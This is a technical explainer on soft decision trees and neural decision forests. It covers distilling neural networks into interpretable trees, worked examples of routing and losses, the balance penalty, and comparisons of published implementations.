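# Soft Decision Trees and Neural Decision Forests as Distillation Targets

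## What is a soft decision tree, and why copy a neural network into one?

A soft decision tree is a decision tree in which every branching point sends each input down both branches, with a probability attached to each. Those probabilities change smoothly as the numbers inside the tree change, so the whole tree can be trained by gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks through many small corrections to their weights. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used such trees to imitate neural networks that people could not follow, hoping that they could follow the trees. The related neural decision forests use the same branching but learn their features and trees together, without imitating another network.

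### Hard decision trees

In an ordinary, or hard, decision tree, an input starts at the top node, called the root. Each internal node applies one test and passes the input to exactly one of its two children, until the input reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Suppose a bank's tree tests whether an applicant earns more than 30,000 a year and then whether the applicant has missed a payment. An applicant who reaches a leaf marked "refuse" can see the reason in the results of those two tests. Frosst and Hinton say trees are appealing because a classification depends on a fairly short sequence of decisions, each based directly on the input data.

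*Distributed Decision Trees* (İrsoy and Alpaydin, 2014) gives formulas for the different forms a test can take. An axis-aligned split compares one input feature with a threshold, as the bank's income test does. An oblique split checks whether a weighted sum of several features exceeds a threshold. On a chart of two features, an axis-aligned split is a horizontal or vertical line, while an oblique split can be a line at any slant. When a diagonal separates the classes, one oblique split can replace many axis-aligned ones. But the reader then has to make sense of a weighted sum, which for an image may include hundreds of pixels.

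Finding the smallest tree that classifies a training set perfectly is NP-hard, which means no known method stays fast as the problem grows. So the usual algorithms are greedy. At each node they search for the test that best separates the examples that reach it, keep the test if it improves some measure such as entropy (how mixed the classes are), and repeat at the children. Afterwards they prune, replacing subtrees with leaves where that helps on held-out data. They never revisit the root to check whether a different first test would have allowed better tests further down.

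Gradient descent could in principle adjust all the tests together, but it relies on the slope of the error, which is how much the error changes when a parameter moves slightly. A hard test has no usable slope. If the bank's threshold moves from 30,000 to 30,001, most likely no applicant in the training data changes sides, so the error doesn't change. If the threshold moves far enough for one applicant to change sides, the error jumps. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Medina-Chico, Suárez and Lutsko (2001), in *Backpropagation in Decision Trees for Regression*, give this as their reason for replacing the step with a smooth curve.

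Another weakness of hard trees is that every split divides the training data, leaving the lower nodes little to learn from. A balanced tree with eight levels of tests, trained on 60,000 examples, has 128 nodes in its bottom row, and each receives about 470 examples. With twelve levels, each receives about 29. A test fitted to so few examples can easily overfit, meaning that it matches quirks of the training data that do not recur in new data. Frosst and Hinton write that the lower parts of a tree tend to overfit unless the training set is exponentially large compared with the depth.

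### Soft routing

The smooth replacement for the step is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 at z = 0, about 0.88 at z = 2 and about 0.12 at z = −2. In a soft tree each node computes a weighted sum of the input features and puts it through a sigmoid:

p(right) = σ(β(w · x + b))

Here x is the input, w holds one weight per feature and b is a constant. The result is the probability that the input goes to the right child, and the left child gets the remainder. Because w normally covers every feature, a soft tree's splits are oblique unless they are restricted.

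The multiplier β is the inverse temperature, which controls how sharp the split is. If the weighted sum plus b is 1, the input goes right with probability 0.73 when β = 1 and 0.993 when β = 5. Medina-Chico and colleagues describe the effect as a threshold that widens into a band. Inputs outside the band go almost entirely to one child, while inputs inside it go to both in appreciable amounts. As β grows without bound, the band narrows to a hard split. *Autoencoder Trees* (2014) likewise describes the hard tree as the special case in which a node's output can only be 0 or 1. Once the shape of a soft tree is fixed, gradient descent can learn all its splits and leaf values.

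The path probability of a node or leaf is the product of the routing probabilities along the path from the root to it. The path probabilities of all the leaves add up to 1. Each leaf in Frosst and Hinton's tree stores a leaf distribution, a set of probabilities over the classes that is learned during training and is then the same for every input. The input changes only how much weight each leaf gets.

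A tree with two levels of tests is enough to show the arithmetic. For one input, the root sends it right with probability 0.8, the root's right child sends it right with probability 0.9, and the left child does so with probability 0.3. There are two classes, A and B, and each leaf stores a probability for A.

| Leaf | Path probability | Probability of A at the leaf | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 0.9 | 0.126 |
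| left, right | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.012 |
| right, left | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.6 | 0.048 |
| right, right | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.1 | 0.072 |

These leaves can give a prediction in two ways. The all-leaf average adds up the last column, which gives A a probability of 0.258. The most-probable-leaf prediction uses only the leaf with the highest path probability, here 0.72, which gives A a probability of 0.1. Both favour B, but with different confidence.

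The most probable leaf and the all-leaf average can also disagree about the class. In another example with the same leaves, an input is close to the boundary at two of the nodes. The root sends it right with probability 0.65, the right child sends it right with 0.55, and the left child sends it right with 0.05. The most probable leaf is again the rightmost, with probability 0.3575, and it gives B a probability of 0.9. The all-leaf average favors A, with a probability of 0.514. Taking the likelier branch at every node also doesn't always lead to the most probable leaf. If the root sends an input right with probability 0.6, the right child splits evenly, and the left child sends 90% of its share one way, each leaf on the right gets 0.3 but one on the left gets 0.36.

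Frosst and Hinton found that averaging over all leaves was slightly more accurate on test data, but they used the most probable leaf because it gives a shorter explanation. In a tree with eight levels of tests, the path to one leaf involves eight sets of weights, while the average involves all 255. *A 65 nm Trustworthy Hypoglycemia Forecasting Engine Achieving 11.3 nJ per Inference* (2026) reports that the computation needed for the exact average grows exponentially with depth. The chip it describes, which forecasts low blood sugar, instead follows paths drawn at random according to the routing probabilities, which gives the right average in expectation. This saves energy, but a randomly drawn path does little to explain the prediction.

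### Where soft trees came from

Soft trees predate Frosst and Hinton's use of them by more than twenty years. *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm* (Jordan and Jacobs, 1993), an MIT memo published in a journal in 1994, described a tree with small gating networks at its branching points and "expert" networks at its leaves. Each expert computes a prediction from the input with a linear formula, sometimes followed by a fixed nonlinearity, and the gating networks blend these predictions on the way up to the root. Jordan and Jacobs argued for soft boundaries because dividing the data generally raises the variance of the model fitted to each part. For instance, the slope of a fitted line varies least when the points are widely spread, and a hard split removes the distant points. With soft boundaries, examples in one region still influence the fit in neighbouring regions.

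A soft decision tree is a hierarchical mixture of experts in which each expert is a fixed distribution. Frosst and Hinton call theirs a "hierarchical mixture of bigots" because, after training, a leaf's distribution does not depend on the input.

Suárez and Lutsko (1999), in *Globally optimal fuzzy decision trees for classification and regression*, started from an ordinary tree instead. They grew a hard tree with CART, a standard greedy algorithm, made its splits soft, and then tuned all the splits together with a rule similar to backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in neural networks. They described the result as "remaining easily interpretable". Two years later, in a paper with Medina-Chico on a version with linear models at the leaves, they conceded that some interpretability is lost because no single leaf is responsible for a prediction any more.

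In a third approach, the tree is soft from the start and grows during training. In *Soft Decision Trees*, İrsoy, Yıldız and Alpaydın (2012) begin with one node and replace a leaf with a small subtree whenever that lowers validation error. Gradient descent adjusts only the new node and its two leaves. Random starting weights worked rather poorly, so they start each new node from the best hard split and let training tilt and soften it. On a noisy sine curve, their soft tree needed seven nodes to reach accuracy comparable to that of a hard tree with 37, because the sigmoids interpolate between neighbouring leaves, while the hard tree has to approximate the curve in steps.

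They then compared soft and hard trees on twenty public data sets. On all ten regression sets, where the task is to predict a number, the soft trees were significantly smaller. Their error was significantly lower on six of these sets and tied on the other four. On one synthetic set, ADD10, the soft tree had 15 nodes and a mean squared error of 0.094, while the hard tree had 202 nodes and an error of 0.267. On the California set, the soft tree had three nodes (one test and two leaves) and the hard tree had 201, with nearly equal error.

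In classification, by contrast, the soft trees won on three data sets, lost on two and tied on five. İrsoy and colleagues found no significant difference overall, although they claim significantly higher accuracy without qualification in their abstract. The five sets with a clear winner are worth examining because the study also included the linear discriminant tree, a hard tree with oblique splits.

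| Data set | Soft tree: accuracy (nodes) | Hard axis-aligned tree: accuracy (nodes) | Hard oblique tree: accuracy (nodes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twonorm | 97.92% (41) | 87.59% (429) | 98.00% (3) |
| German | 75.74% (16) | 69.07% (142) | 74.16% (7) |
| Polyadenylation | 77.41% (21) | 69.81% (558) | 77.45% (5) |
| Spambase | 78.38% (22) | 90.14% (155) | 89.86% (13) |
| Magic | 81.27% (17) | 84.09% (1,072) | 83.07% (40) |

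On the three datasets where the soft tree beat the ordinary one, the hard oblique tree did about as well with fewer nodes, so the advantage there probably came from the slanted cuts rather than the soft routing. The regression comparison didn't include a hard oblique tree, so it can't separate the effects of slanted cuts and soft routing, though smooth interpolation plausibly helps when the target is smooth. Node counts also make soft trees look simpler than they are, because a soft node stores a weight for every feature, while an axis-aligned node stores only a feature's name and a threshold. The 12-point loss on Spambase is large, and İrsoy and colleagues list getting stuck at local minima, settings that no small change improves, as a drawback of gradient descent in these trees.

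### Why copy a network?

None of this is a strong reason to prefer a soft tree for its accuracy, and deep networks usually generalize better than trees of any sort. Frosst and Hinton wanted the network's accuracy in a model whose decisions they could explain.

Frosst and Hinton argue that a neural network is hard to explain because it relies on hierarchical features, with each hidden layer computing its features from those of the layer before. One can work out what activates a unit in the first layer, since its inputs are pixels, and what effect a unit in the last layer has, since it feeds the output. Both are much harder to work out for units in the layers between, where each unit's effect depends on what all the others in its layer are doing. A network can also be reliable by combining a very large number of weak regularities in the data, and nothing inside it marks which are real and which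 are accidents of the training set. They conclude that it "seems wise to abandon the idea" of explaining a decision through individual hidden units. Instead, they propose a model that reaches similar answers through hierarchical decisions, where every node applies its weights to the raw input.

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) had already presented TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a trained network and builds a decision tree from its responses. Frosst and Hinton added a tree that gradient descent can fit to the network's full output through distillation.

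Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another that has already finished training, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, use the teacher's class probabilities as soft targets, in place of the correct labels or together with them. A label says only that an image shows a 2. The teacher's probabilities also indicate whether this particular 2 looks more like a 3 or more like a 7, and so they carry information about how the teacher generalizes. These secondary probabilities can be as small as one in a million, too small to affect training, so Hinton and colleagues divide the teacher's class scores by a temperature before converting them to probabilities. With two classes scored 10 and 0, the lesser class gets about 0.00005 at temperature 1 and about 0.12 at temperature 5. (This temperature acts on class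 scores. The inverse temperature β acts on the routing inside a tree.)

Their experiment with handwritten digits illustrates how much soft targets can convey. A large network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 when trained on the labels without regularization, but 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft targets. In another run, they removed every 3 from the student's training data. The student still classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly after they raised its built-in tendency to answer "3". They chose the size of that increase using the test set itself.

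Both models in that experiment were neural networks, so the results are weak evidence about trees. But the reason for the gain applies well to trees, because their lower nodes are short of data and soft targets supply more information per example. A teacher can also label unlabelled examples, which Frosst and Hinton suggest as a way to meet the tree's need for large amounts of data.

A student can be judged by its accuracy, the share of inputs it answers correctly, or by its fidelity, the share on which it gives the teacher's answer, right or wrong. A teacher and a student that are each 95% accurate can disagree on up to 10% of inputs if they make mistakes on different ones.

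Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, show why the fidelity figure must also be interpreted carefully. Suppose three independently trained models have accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest can agree with the strongest on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one must agree with it on at least 70%. The middle model agrees more because it is more accurate, even though it was not trained to copy the strongest. To separate imitation from general competence, Stanton and colleagues distil a second student from an unrelated teacher and check whether the first student agrees with its own teacher more than the second student agrees with that same teacher.

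In their experiments, the two measures often diverged. A student network with the same architecture as its teacher could in principle match it perfectly, but it fell well short on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With little distillation data, the student was even more accurate than its teacher, which was possible only because it had failed to copy the teacher. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) report a similar result for language models in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*. Distillation raised small students' scores on mathematical problems, but a student's score had no statistically significant relation to how often it agreed with its teacher.

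A soft tree may also be unable to represent the teacher's function. Whether that matters depends on how the tree is used. Frosst and Hinton use it in place of the network, so what matters is its accuracy. Someone who keeps using the network and reads the tree to understand the network's decisions needs fidelity, which good accuracy does not guarantee.

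## How is a soft tree trained to imitate a network?

When Frosst and Hinton distil a network into a soft tree, the tree takes only class probabilities from the network, not weights or hidden layers, so any classifier that outputs probabilities can be the teacher. For one data set, they used an ensemble of networks as the teacher.

### The tree and its targets

Frosst and Hinton fix the depth of the tree in advance, whereas İrsoy and colleagues let their trees grow. A tree with D levels of tests has 2^D − 1 internal nodes and 2^D leaves, so eight levels give 255 nodes and 256 leaves. Each internal node has a filter (one weight per input feature) and a bias, and it routes inputs with the sigmoid formula given earlier. The inverse temperature β is meant to prevent very soft decisions. For 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, each filter has 784 weights, so the internal nodes of an eight-level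 tree have 200,175 learned weights and biases in total.

Each leaf has one adjustable score φₖ for every class k. The softmax function turns these scores into the leaf distribution:

Qₖ = exp(φₖ) / Σⱼ exp(φⱼ)

With two classes and scores of 1 and 0, the softmax gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Gradient descent can change the scores freely because the softmax keeps all the probabilities positive and makes them add up to 1.

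The targets are "a composite of the true labels and the predictions of the neural network". The obvious composite is a weighted average:

T = a · y + (1 − a) · q

Here y puts all the probability on the correct class, q is the teacher's prediction and a is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose an image shows a 2, and the teacher gives 0.90 to 2, 0.07 to 3 and 0.03 to 7. With a = 0.5, the target probabilities are 0.95, 0.035 and 0.015. Frosst and Hinton don't give the mixing weights, β, the learning rate or the batch size. They also don't say whether they softened the teacher's probabilities with a temperature, so anyone who repeats the experiment has to search for these settings.

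The mixing weight a affects whether the tree copies the teacher's mistakes. Suppose the teacher mistakes another 2 for a 7, giving 0.4 to 2 and 0.6 to 7. If a = 0, the target favours 7 and the tree learns the mistake. If a = 0.5, the target gives 0.7 to 2. Adding labels therefore makes the tree more accurate but less faithful to the teacher.

Training a student on a teacher's probabilities, rather than only its top answers, may pass on the teacher's particular way of generalizing. In *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026), students trained on a teacher's soft targets matched that teacher's scores more closely than those of a near-identical second teacher, by small but measurable margins. A student trained only on the teacher's top answers matched its scores no more closely than the second teacher's, although it was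 as accurate as a student trained on the ordinary labels. This is indirect evidence about trees, because the study was on network traffic.

An ordinary decision tree can also learn from soft targets. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) fits a CART tree to a network's probabilities by treating each class probability as a number to predict. *MotherTree* (2026) uses a cruder method as a baseline, drawing a label at random from the teacher's probabilities for each training example and adding the relabelled examples to the original data. If the teacher gives class A a probability of 0.7, the example gets the label A 70% of the time, which is right on average but noisy. Both methods still build the tree greedily, whereas in a soft tree the targets can influence every split at once.

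One training step then goes as follows:

1. Take a small batch of training inputs and their targets.
2. Compute the routing probabilities at every node for every input, and from them the path probability of every leaf.
3. Compute the loss, which measures how far the leaves are from the targets, and add a penalty for lopsided splits.
4. Compute the gradient and move all the filters, biases and leaf scores slightly in the direction that lowers the total.

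Training a soft tree is slower than growing a hard tree because every input passes through every node. *Soft Decision Tree classifier* (Shamir, 2025) describes an implementation that follows the 2017 design but trains on labels, without a teacher. Its three-level trees typically took 30 to 60 seconds to train on a graphics processor, while the other methods Shamir compared, including ordinary trees and forests, took a few seconds at most.

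### The loss as printed, and two ways to repair it

For an input x with target T, Frosst and Hinton print this loss as their equation 3:

L(x) = −log( Σₗ Pₗ(x) Σₖ Tₖ log Qₗₖ )

Pₗ(x) is the path probability of leaf l, and Qₗₖ is the probability that leaf l gives to class k. The formula is unusable for training as written, because the outer logarithm is taken of a number that is never positive. The sum inside the outer brackets adds up logarithms of probabilities with positive weights. Probabilities are at most 1, so their logarithms and this sum are at most zero, and only positive numbers have real logarithms.

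The simplest repair is to delete the outer logarithm:

per-leaf loss = −Σₗ Pₗ(x) Σₖ Tₖ log Qₗₖ

This loss takes the cross entropy between the target and each leaf separately, then averages the results, weighted by path probability. Cross entropy measures how badly predicted probabilities fit a target, and it is lowest when the two are equal. The loss also matches the wording of the paper, where Frosst and Hinton say they minimize the cross entropy between each leaf, weighted by its path probability, and the target. *A Survey of Techniques All Classifiers Can Learn from Deep Networks* (2019) describes the loss in nearly the same words.

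The other repair averages the leaves before taking the logarithm:

averaged-prediction loss = −Σₖ Tₖ log( Σₗ Pₗ(x) Qₗₖ )

This is the cross entropy between the target and the average over all leaves. With ordinary labels, it is the negative log-likelihood of a mixture, the standard loss for the mixtures of experts that soft trees descend from. The outer logarithm in the printed equation may be left over from that form, though this is a guess.

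(One could also keep the outer logarithm and move the minus sign inside it. That gives the logarithm of the per-leaf loss, which has the same best routing for any single input but gives extra weight to inputs the tree already handles well.)

A tree with one node and two leaves shows why the choice matters. One leaf holds the distribution (0.9, 0.1), the other holds (0.1, 0.9), and the target is (0.7, 0.3). Using natural logarithms, the cross entropy of the first leaf is

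−(0.7 × log 0.9 + 0.3 × log 0.1) = 0.76

and that of the other leaf is 1.64. The table gives both losses for different routing probabilities.

| Probability of the first leaf | Averaged prediction | Per-leaf loss | Averaged-prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.9, 0.1) | **0.76** | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | (0.82, 0.18) | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 0.75 | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.98 | **0.61** |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.20 | 0.69 |
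| 0 | (0.1, 0.9) | 1.64 | 1.64 |

The per-leaf loss is a straight line between 0.76 and 1.64, and it is lowest when all the weight is on the better leaf. With any number of leaves, a weighted average of fixed numbers is smallest when all the weight is on the smallest one, so the per-leaf loss for each input is lowest under hard routing. The averaged-prediction loss is lowest at a routing probability of 0.75, where the blend of the two leaves equals the target exactly. No routing can bring the loss below 0.61 in this example, because that is the cross entropy of the target with itself.

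This difference comes from the soft target. If a single input has the plain label (1, 0) as its target, both losses are lowest when the input goes entirely to the first leaf. The best routing differs between the losses when the teacher splits its probability between the classes. Labels can have the same effect across a group of inputs. If 70% of a group of near-identical inputs have one label and 30% the other, their average loss is the same as with a target of 0.7 and 0.3. For handwritten digits, a good teacher gives nearly all the probability to one class on most images, so the choice of loss probably matters less there than for classes that overlap.

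The two losses also train the leaves differently. Suppose an input with label A reaches each of two leaves with probability 0.5, and the leaves predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) for classes A and B. Under the per-leaf loss, both leaves move towards A with weight 0.5, their path probability, even though the second specializes in B. Under the averaged-prediction loss, each leaf's weight is its share of the probability that the tree gave to the correct answer. The first leaf supplied 90% of that probability, so the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the second leaf changes little. This loss therefore lets leaves specialize while the routing is still soft.

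With the per-leaf loss, the best distribution for a leaf is the average of the training targets, weighted by the probability that each input reaches the leaf. If three inputs reach a leaf with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, and their targets for class A are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the best value for A is (0.72 + 0.30 + 0.02) / 1.4 = 0.74. A reader can interpret such a leaf on its own, as a summary of the inputs that reach it. With the averaged-prediction loss, a reader can't do this, because a leaf may take an extreme value that only makes sense when averaged with the values of other leaves.

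The per-leaf loss therefore better matches the prediction Frosst and Hinton use, which comes from the most probable leaf alone. In the example, a 0.75/0.25 split minimizes the averaged-prediction loss, but the most probable leaf then gives class A a probability of 0.9, where the teacher gave 0.7.

At least one public implementation nonetheless uses the averaged prediction. *Cascading Decision Tree*, the repository for a 2020 paper on explainable reinforcement learning by Zihan Ding and colleagues, includes a soft tree of the 2017 kind. Its code applies the softmax at each leaf, averages the resulting distributions by path probability and takes the logarithm. An older training script in the repository, filed under "deprecated", applies the standard negative log-likelihood loss to the result. The same script measures accuracy with only the most probable leaf, so any blending of leaves learned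 in training is lost at test time.

Most related methods also blend the leaves. Zeng, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *From Soft Trees to Hard Trees*, fit some of their regression trees by maximizing the likelihood of the mixture. The trees in *Efficient Fraud Detection Using Deep Boosting Decision Trees* (2023) also predict with the average over all leaves. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026) averages the leaves' raw scores and then applies the softmax once. In the two-leaf example, this version would also blend the leaves, matching the target at a split of about 0.69 to 0.31. The code of *Cascading Decision Tree* includes a comment rejecting that order of operations. Two soft trees can therefore share a design but differ in their training and in what their leaves mean, so a published accuracy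 figure is hard to interpret without knowing the loss.

### Why nodes get stuck

Both losses depend on the sigmoid having a usable slope. Under the per-leaf loss, a small change in a node's scaled weighted sum (the number that goes into the sigmoid) changes the loss for one input at the rate

P × p(1 − p) × (C_right − C_left)

P is the path probability of the node, and p is the probability that it sends the input right. C_right and C_left are the expected cross entropies if the input goes right or left. The factor p(1 − p) is the slope of the sigmoid. It is 0.25 when the node splits the input evenly, 0.0099 when p is 0.99 and about 0.001 when p is 0.999. When p is this close to 1, the sigmoid is saturated, or almost flat, so gradient descent barely changes the filter, however wrong the routing is.

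Sending a single input almost entirely one way can be harmless, since a good node should be confident about most of what it receives. It becomes a problem when a node sends nearly everything the same way. Suppose a node routes 99.9% of every input to the right. The leaves on the left then learn at a thousandth of the normal rate, because their updates shrink with their path probabilities. They stay close to their arbitrary starting values, so sending more inputs to them would usually make the loss worse. The node's gradient is therefore nearly zero and may point the wrong way. Frosst and Hinton report that their trees tended to get stuck on plateaus where one or more nodes gave almost all the probability to one subtree. Every node in the other subtree then has almost no effect. If this happens at the root of an eight-level tree, 127 of the 255 nodes are wasted.

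A large β makes saturation more likely. When an input's weighted sum plus bias is 1, raising β from 1 to 5 reduces the slope with respect to that total from 0.197 to 0.033, even though the slope is multiplied by β. Sharper routing makes the tree easier to read but harder to train, which is one reason to raise β gradually during training.

Zeng and colleagues studied this difficulty by fitting a two-level tree to a function with four flat steps, the smallest tree that can represent it. Gradient descent reached a poor solution after about 15,000 steps, oscillated, escaped to a better one and then stopped improving on a wide plateau. The tree reached its best performance only when the splits started close to the right places. Giving the leaves the correct values in advance wasn't enough when the splits started at random. With β at 3 or 5, the loss surface near a local optimum had both steep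 curves and large plateaus. This was regression, and they say that hardening, at least, tends to go well in classification. But if a four-step function is this hard to fit, a tree with 255 filters of 784 weights each could plausibly reach very different solutions from one run to the next.

Neglected leaves also occur in trees that avoid soft routing. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) examines trees trained with a straight-through estimator, which routes each input down a single path but computes gradients as if the choice had been smooth. On two regression data sets where this method did much worse than the alternative, it left many leaves underused. Updating four leaves for each input, instead of one, spread the data more evenly. Leaves probably become underused because a leaf that isn't updated can't adjust as the splits above it change, so it becomes steadily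 less useful.

### The balance penalty

Frosst and Hinton deal with stuck nodes by adding a penalty that rises when a node neglects one of its subtrees. For node i they first compute the average share of its input that goes right:

αᵢ = Σₓ Pᵢ(x) pᵢ(x) / Σₓ Pᵢ(x)

Pᵢ(x) is the probability that input x reaches node i, and pᵢ(x) is the probability that the node then sends it right. α is the average of pᵢ(x) weighted by Pᵢ(x), so each input counts in proportion to its probability of reaching the node. If three inputs reach a node with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and then go right with probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, α is (0.72 + 0.20 + 0.01) / 1.5 = 0.62.

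The desired shares are 0.5 and 0.5, and the actual ones are α and 1 − α. The penalty for the node is the cross entropy between them:

−0.5 log α − 0.5 log(1 − α)

The derivative of a node's penalty with respect to α is (α − 0.5) / (α(1 − α)), which is zero only at α = 0.5. An even split therefore has the lowest penalty, log 2, or 0.69. Mild imbalance adds little, since a 60/40 split has a penalty of 0.71. The penalty rises to −0.5 × (log 0.9 + log 0.1) = 1.20 for a 90/10 split and 2.31 for a 99/1 split. The total penalty is the sum of these values over all internal nodes, multiplied by a strength factor λ that is set before training.

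The logarithms let the penalty free a stuck node. If a node sends every input right with the same probability, so that p = α, the slope of the penalty with respect to α has α(1 − α) in the denominator. The sigmoid contributes the same α(1 − α) as a multiplier, so the two cancel and the slope of the penalty with respect to the sigmoid's input is α − 0.5. As the node saturates, the slope of the classification loss vanishes, but the slope of the penalty approaches one half in magnitude.

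*Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data* (2024) compares each leaf's share of the data with an equal share, using either cross-entropy or squared differences. The squared version has no term that grows as a share approaches zero, so the penalty also flattens where the sigmoid is flat. Equal leaf shares are also a demanding target, because they require every node in the tree to split its input evenly.

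Frosst and Hinton say the penalty increased accuracy, but they don't give the size of the gain. The penalty is based on the assumption that a tree which uses its subtrees about equally will suit most classification tasks. They add that this assumption becomes less plausible further down the tree, where a node may be responsible for only two classes in unequal proportions. Suppose a node near the bottom receives 80 images of a 3 and 20 of an 8. Separating them perfectly gives an 80/20 split and a penalty of 0.92. To reach the minimum penalty of 0.69, the node would have to send 30 of the 3s along with the 8s.

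Their solution was to make the penalty weaker with depth, in proportion to 2^(−d), where d is the depth of the node. The printed formula for the total leaves this factor out. *POETREE* (2022), which uses soft trees to model decisions made over time, writes it inside the sum:

C = −λ Σᵢ 2^(−dᵢ) [0.5 log αᵢ + 0.5 log(1 − αᵢ)]

If the root has depth 0, the bottom row of an eight-level tree has depth 7, and its penalty is 128 times weaker than the root's.

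The factor 2^(−d) gives each level of the tree the same total weight in the penalty, because the number of nodes doubles at every level. Without it, the 128 nodes in the bottom row of a 255-node tree would account for half of the penalty. The factor also keeps the penalty in proportion to the classification loss. If the splits above a node at depth d are balanced, the node receives about 2^(−d) of the data, and its influence on the average classification loss shrinks by about the same factor. But α is a ratio, so its size doesn't depend on how much data reaches the node. Without the factor, the penalty would become about twice as strong relative to the classification loss with every level.

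Small batches also make α noisy at the lower nodes, because α is an average over the inputs in a batch and few of them reach those nodes. With a batch of 64 and balanced splits, a node at depth 7 receives the equivalent of half an input. Its α then depends mostly on one or two images and may be close to 0 or 1 even if the node is balanced over the whole data set. The penalty would push such a node in different directions from batch to batch.

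To get a steadier estimate, Frosst and Hinton keep a running average of each node's shares that gives older batches less weight. The average's effective length grows exponentially with depth. If it doubles at every level, a node at depth 7 averages over 128 times as many batches as the root, so both estimates use about the same amount of data. They report much better test accuracy with both the weaker penalty and the longer averages at depth, again without separate figures.

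*Cascading Decision Tree* keeps the 2^(−d) factor but computes α from the current batch alone. This is probably adequate for its purposes, since its training script uses batches of 1,280, and the bottom nodes of a four-level tree would get about 160 inputs each. It also adds the penalty once for each child instead of once for each node. The penalty is the same for α and 1 − α, so this doubles it, and a λ copied from the code would give half the penalty in the published formula.

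Other researchers have used the penalty outside classification. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) applies it, with the same decay, to trees that learn a reward function from people's preferences between pairs of demonstrations.

A balance penalty doesn't make routing decisive, however. A node has an α of 0.5, and so gets the minimum penalty, whether it sends half its inputs firmly left and half firmly right or splits every input evenly between the two. When Zeng and colleagues trained a regression tree with a balance penalty, the soft tree performed well but its hard version was much worse. *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data* therefore adds a second penalty for spreading an input across many leaves. This penalty is also one of the methods for making soft trees simpler.

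### More training data from the teacher

The penalty gives each branch a share of the data but doesn't add any. To get more, Frosst and Hinton suggest using the teacher-labelled examples mentioned earlier. These have no true label to mix with the teacher's prediction, so the prediction alone is the target. Someone with 60,000 labelled photographs and a million unlabelled ones could train the tree on all of them.

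Deeper trees need more training data, because each extra level doubles the number of examples required to keep the same number per node in the bottom row. A twelve-level tree would need 960,000 examples to match an eight-level tree trained on 60,000. The teacher network supplies the labels, which requires running it once per input.

Extra data mainly reduces overfitting and can't fix a mismatch between the tree's form and the teacher's function. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) groups the soft tree with other students whose form limits them more than their size does, such as networks whose weights can take only a few values. If no eight-level tree with linear filters can reproduce the teacher's boundary between two classes, more examples will only help find the tree that best approximates it.

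When unlabelled data is scarce, Frosst and Hinton suggest that a generative model could produce synthetic inputs from a distribution close to that of the real data, though they report no results from this approach. The inputs should be realistic because a network can give confident but arbitrary answers on inputs unlike its training data, and the tree would learn to imitate those answers. The tree also has a limited number of splits, so any it uses to copy the network on unrealistic images are unavailable for real ones. Random noise, though easy to generate in unlimited amounts, would teach the tree mostly about images it will never have to classify.

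In reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act by trial and error, the teacher is a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. Running the policy in a simulator generates as many training inputs as needed. *Cascading Decision Tree* trains trees this way for tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart and landing a simulated spacecraft. One of its collection scripts is set to run 3,000 episodes and saves the action the policy chose in each situation. The code for saving the policy's probabilities is commented out, so the tree gets no soft targets from this script.

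Situations collected from the teacher can also differ from those the tree encounters. A tree that steers slightly worse than its teacher will drift into positions the teacher never visited, where it has had no training. The repository includes a comparison with DAgger, a method that addresses this by letting the student act, labeling the resulting situations with the actions the teacher would have taken, and adding them to the training data.

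## How does a neural decision forest learn its features and trees together?

A neural decision forest is a set of soft trees on top of a neural network. The network and the trees learn together from the labels, without a teacher. *Deep Neural Decision Forests* (Kontschieder, Fiterau and colleagues, 2015) therefore compares its forests with the same kind of network ending in a softmax layer. A neural forest needs its network for every prediction because the network computes the features that the trees use, whereas Frosst and Hinton's tree can make predictions without the network it learned from.

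Random forests, which average the predictions of many hard trees, were common in computer vision by 2015, but they typically used hand-chosen features. Deep networks did better largely because they learned their features along with the classifier. A greedily grown tree can't be trained jointly with the layers below it because it provides no gradient for adjusting them. In 2014 Samuel Rota Bulò and Kontschieder put small networks inside the splits of a forest, but they trained each split separately. Suárez and Lutsko trained all the splits of their fuzzy trees together, but on fixed features.

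### From network outputs to routing probabilities

The last layer of the network produces one number fₙ(x) for every split n in the forest. A sigmoid turns it into a routing probability:

dₙ(x) = σ(fₙ(x))

Here dₙ is the probability that the input goes left, whereas the earlier formulas gave the probability of going right. A tree with five levels of tests needs 31 of these probabilities, so ten such trees need 310. Any output can control any split, because the outputs have no meaning before training. *Label Distribution Learning Forests* uses the same arrangement, and *Deep Differentiable Random Forests for Age Estimation* (2019) assigns outputs to splits at random before training.

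The rest of the tree works as before. If μ_ℓ(x) is the path probability of leaf ℓ and π_ℓy is the probability that the leaf gives to class y, the tree's prediction is the all-leaf average,

P(y | x) = Σ_ℓ μ_ℓ(x) π_ℓy

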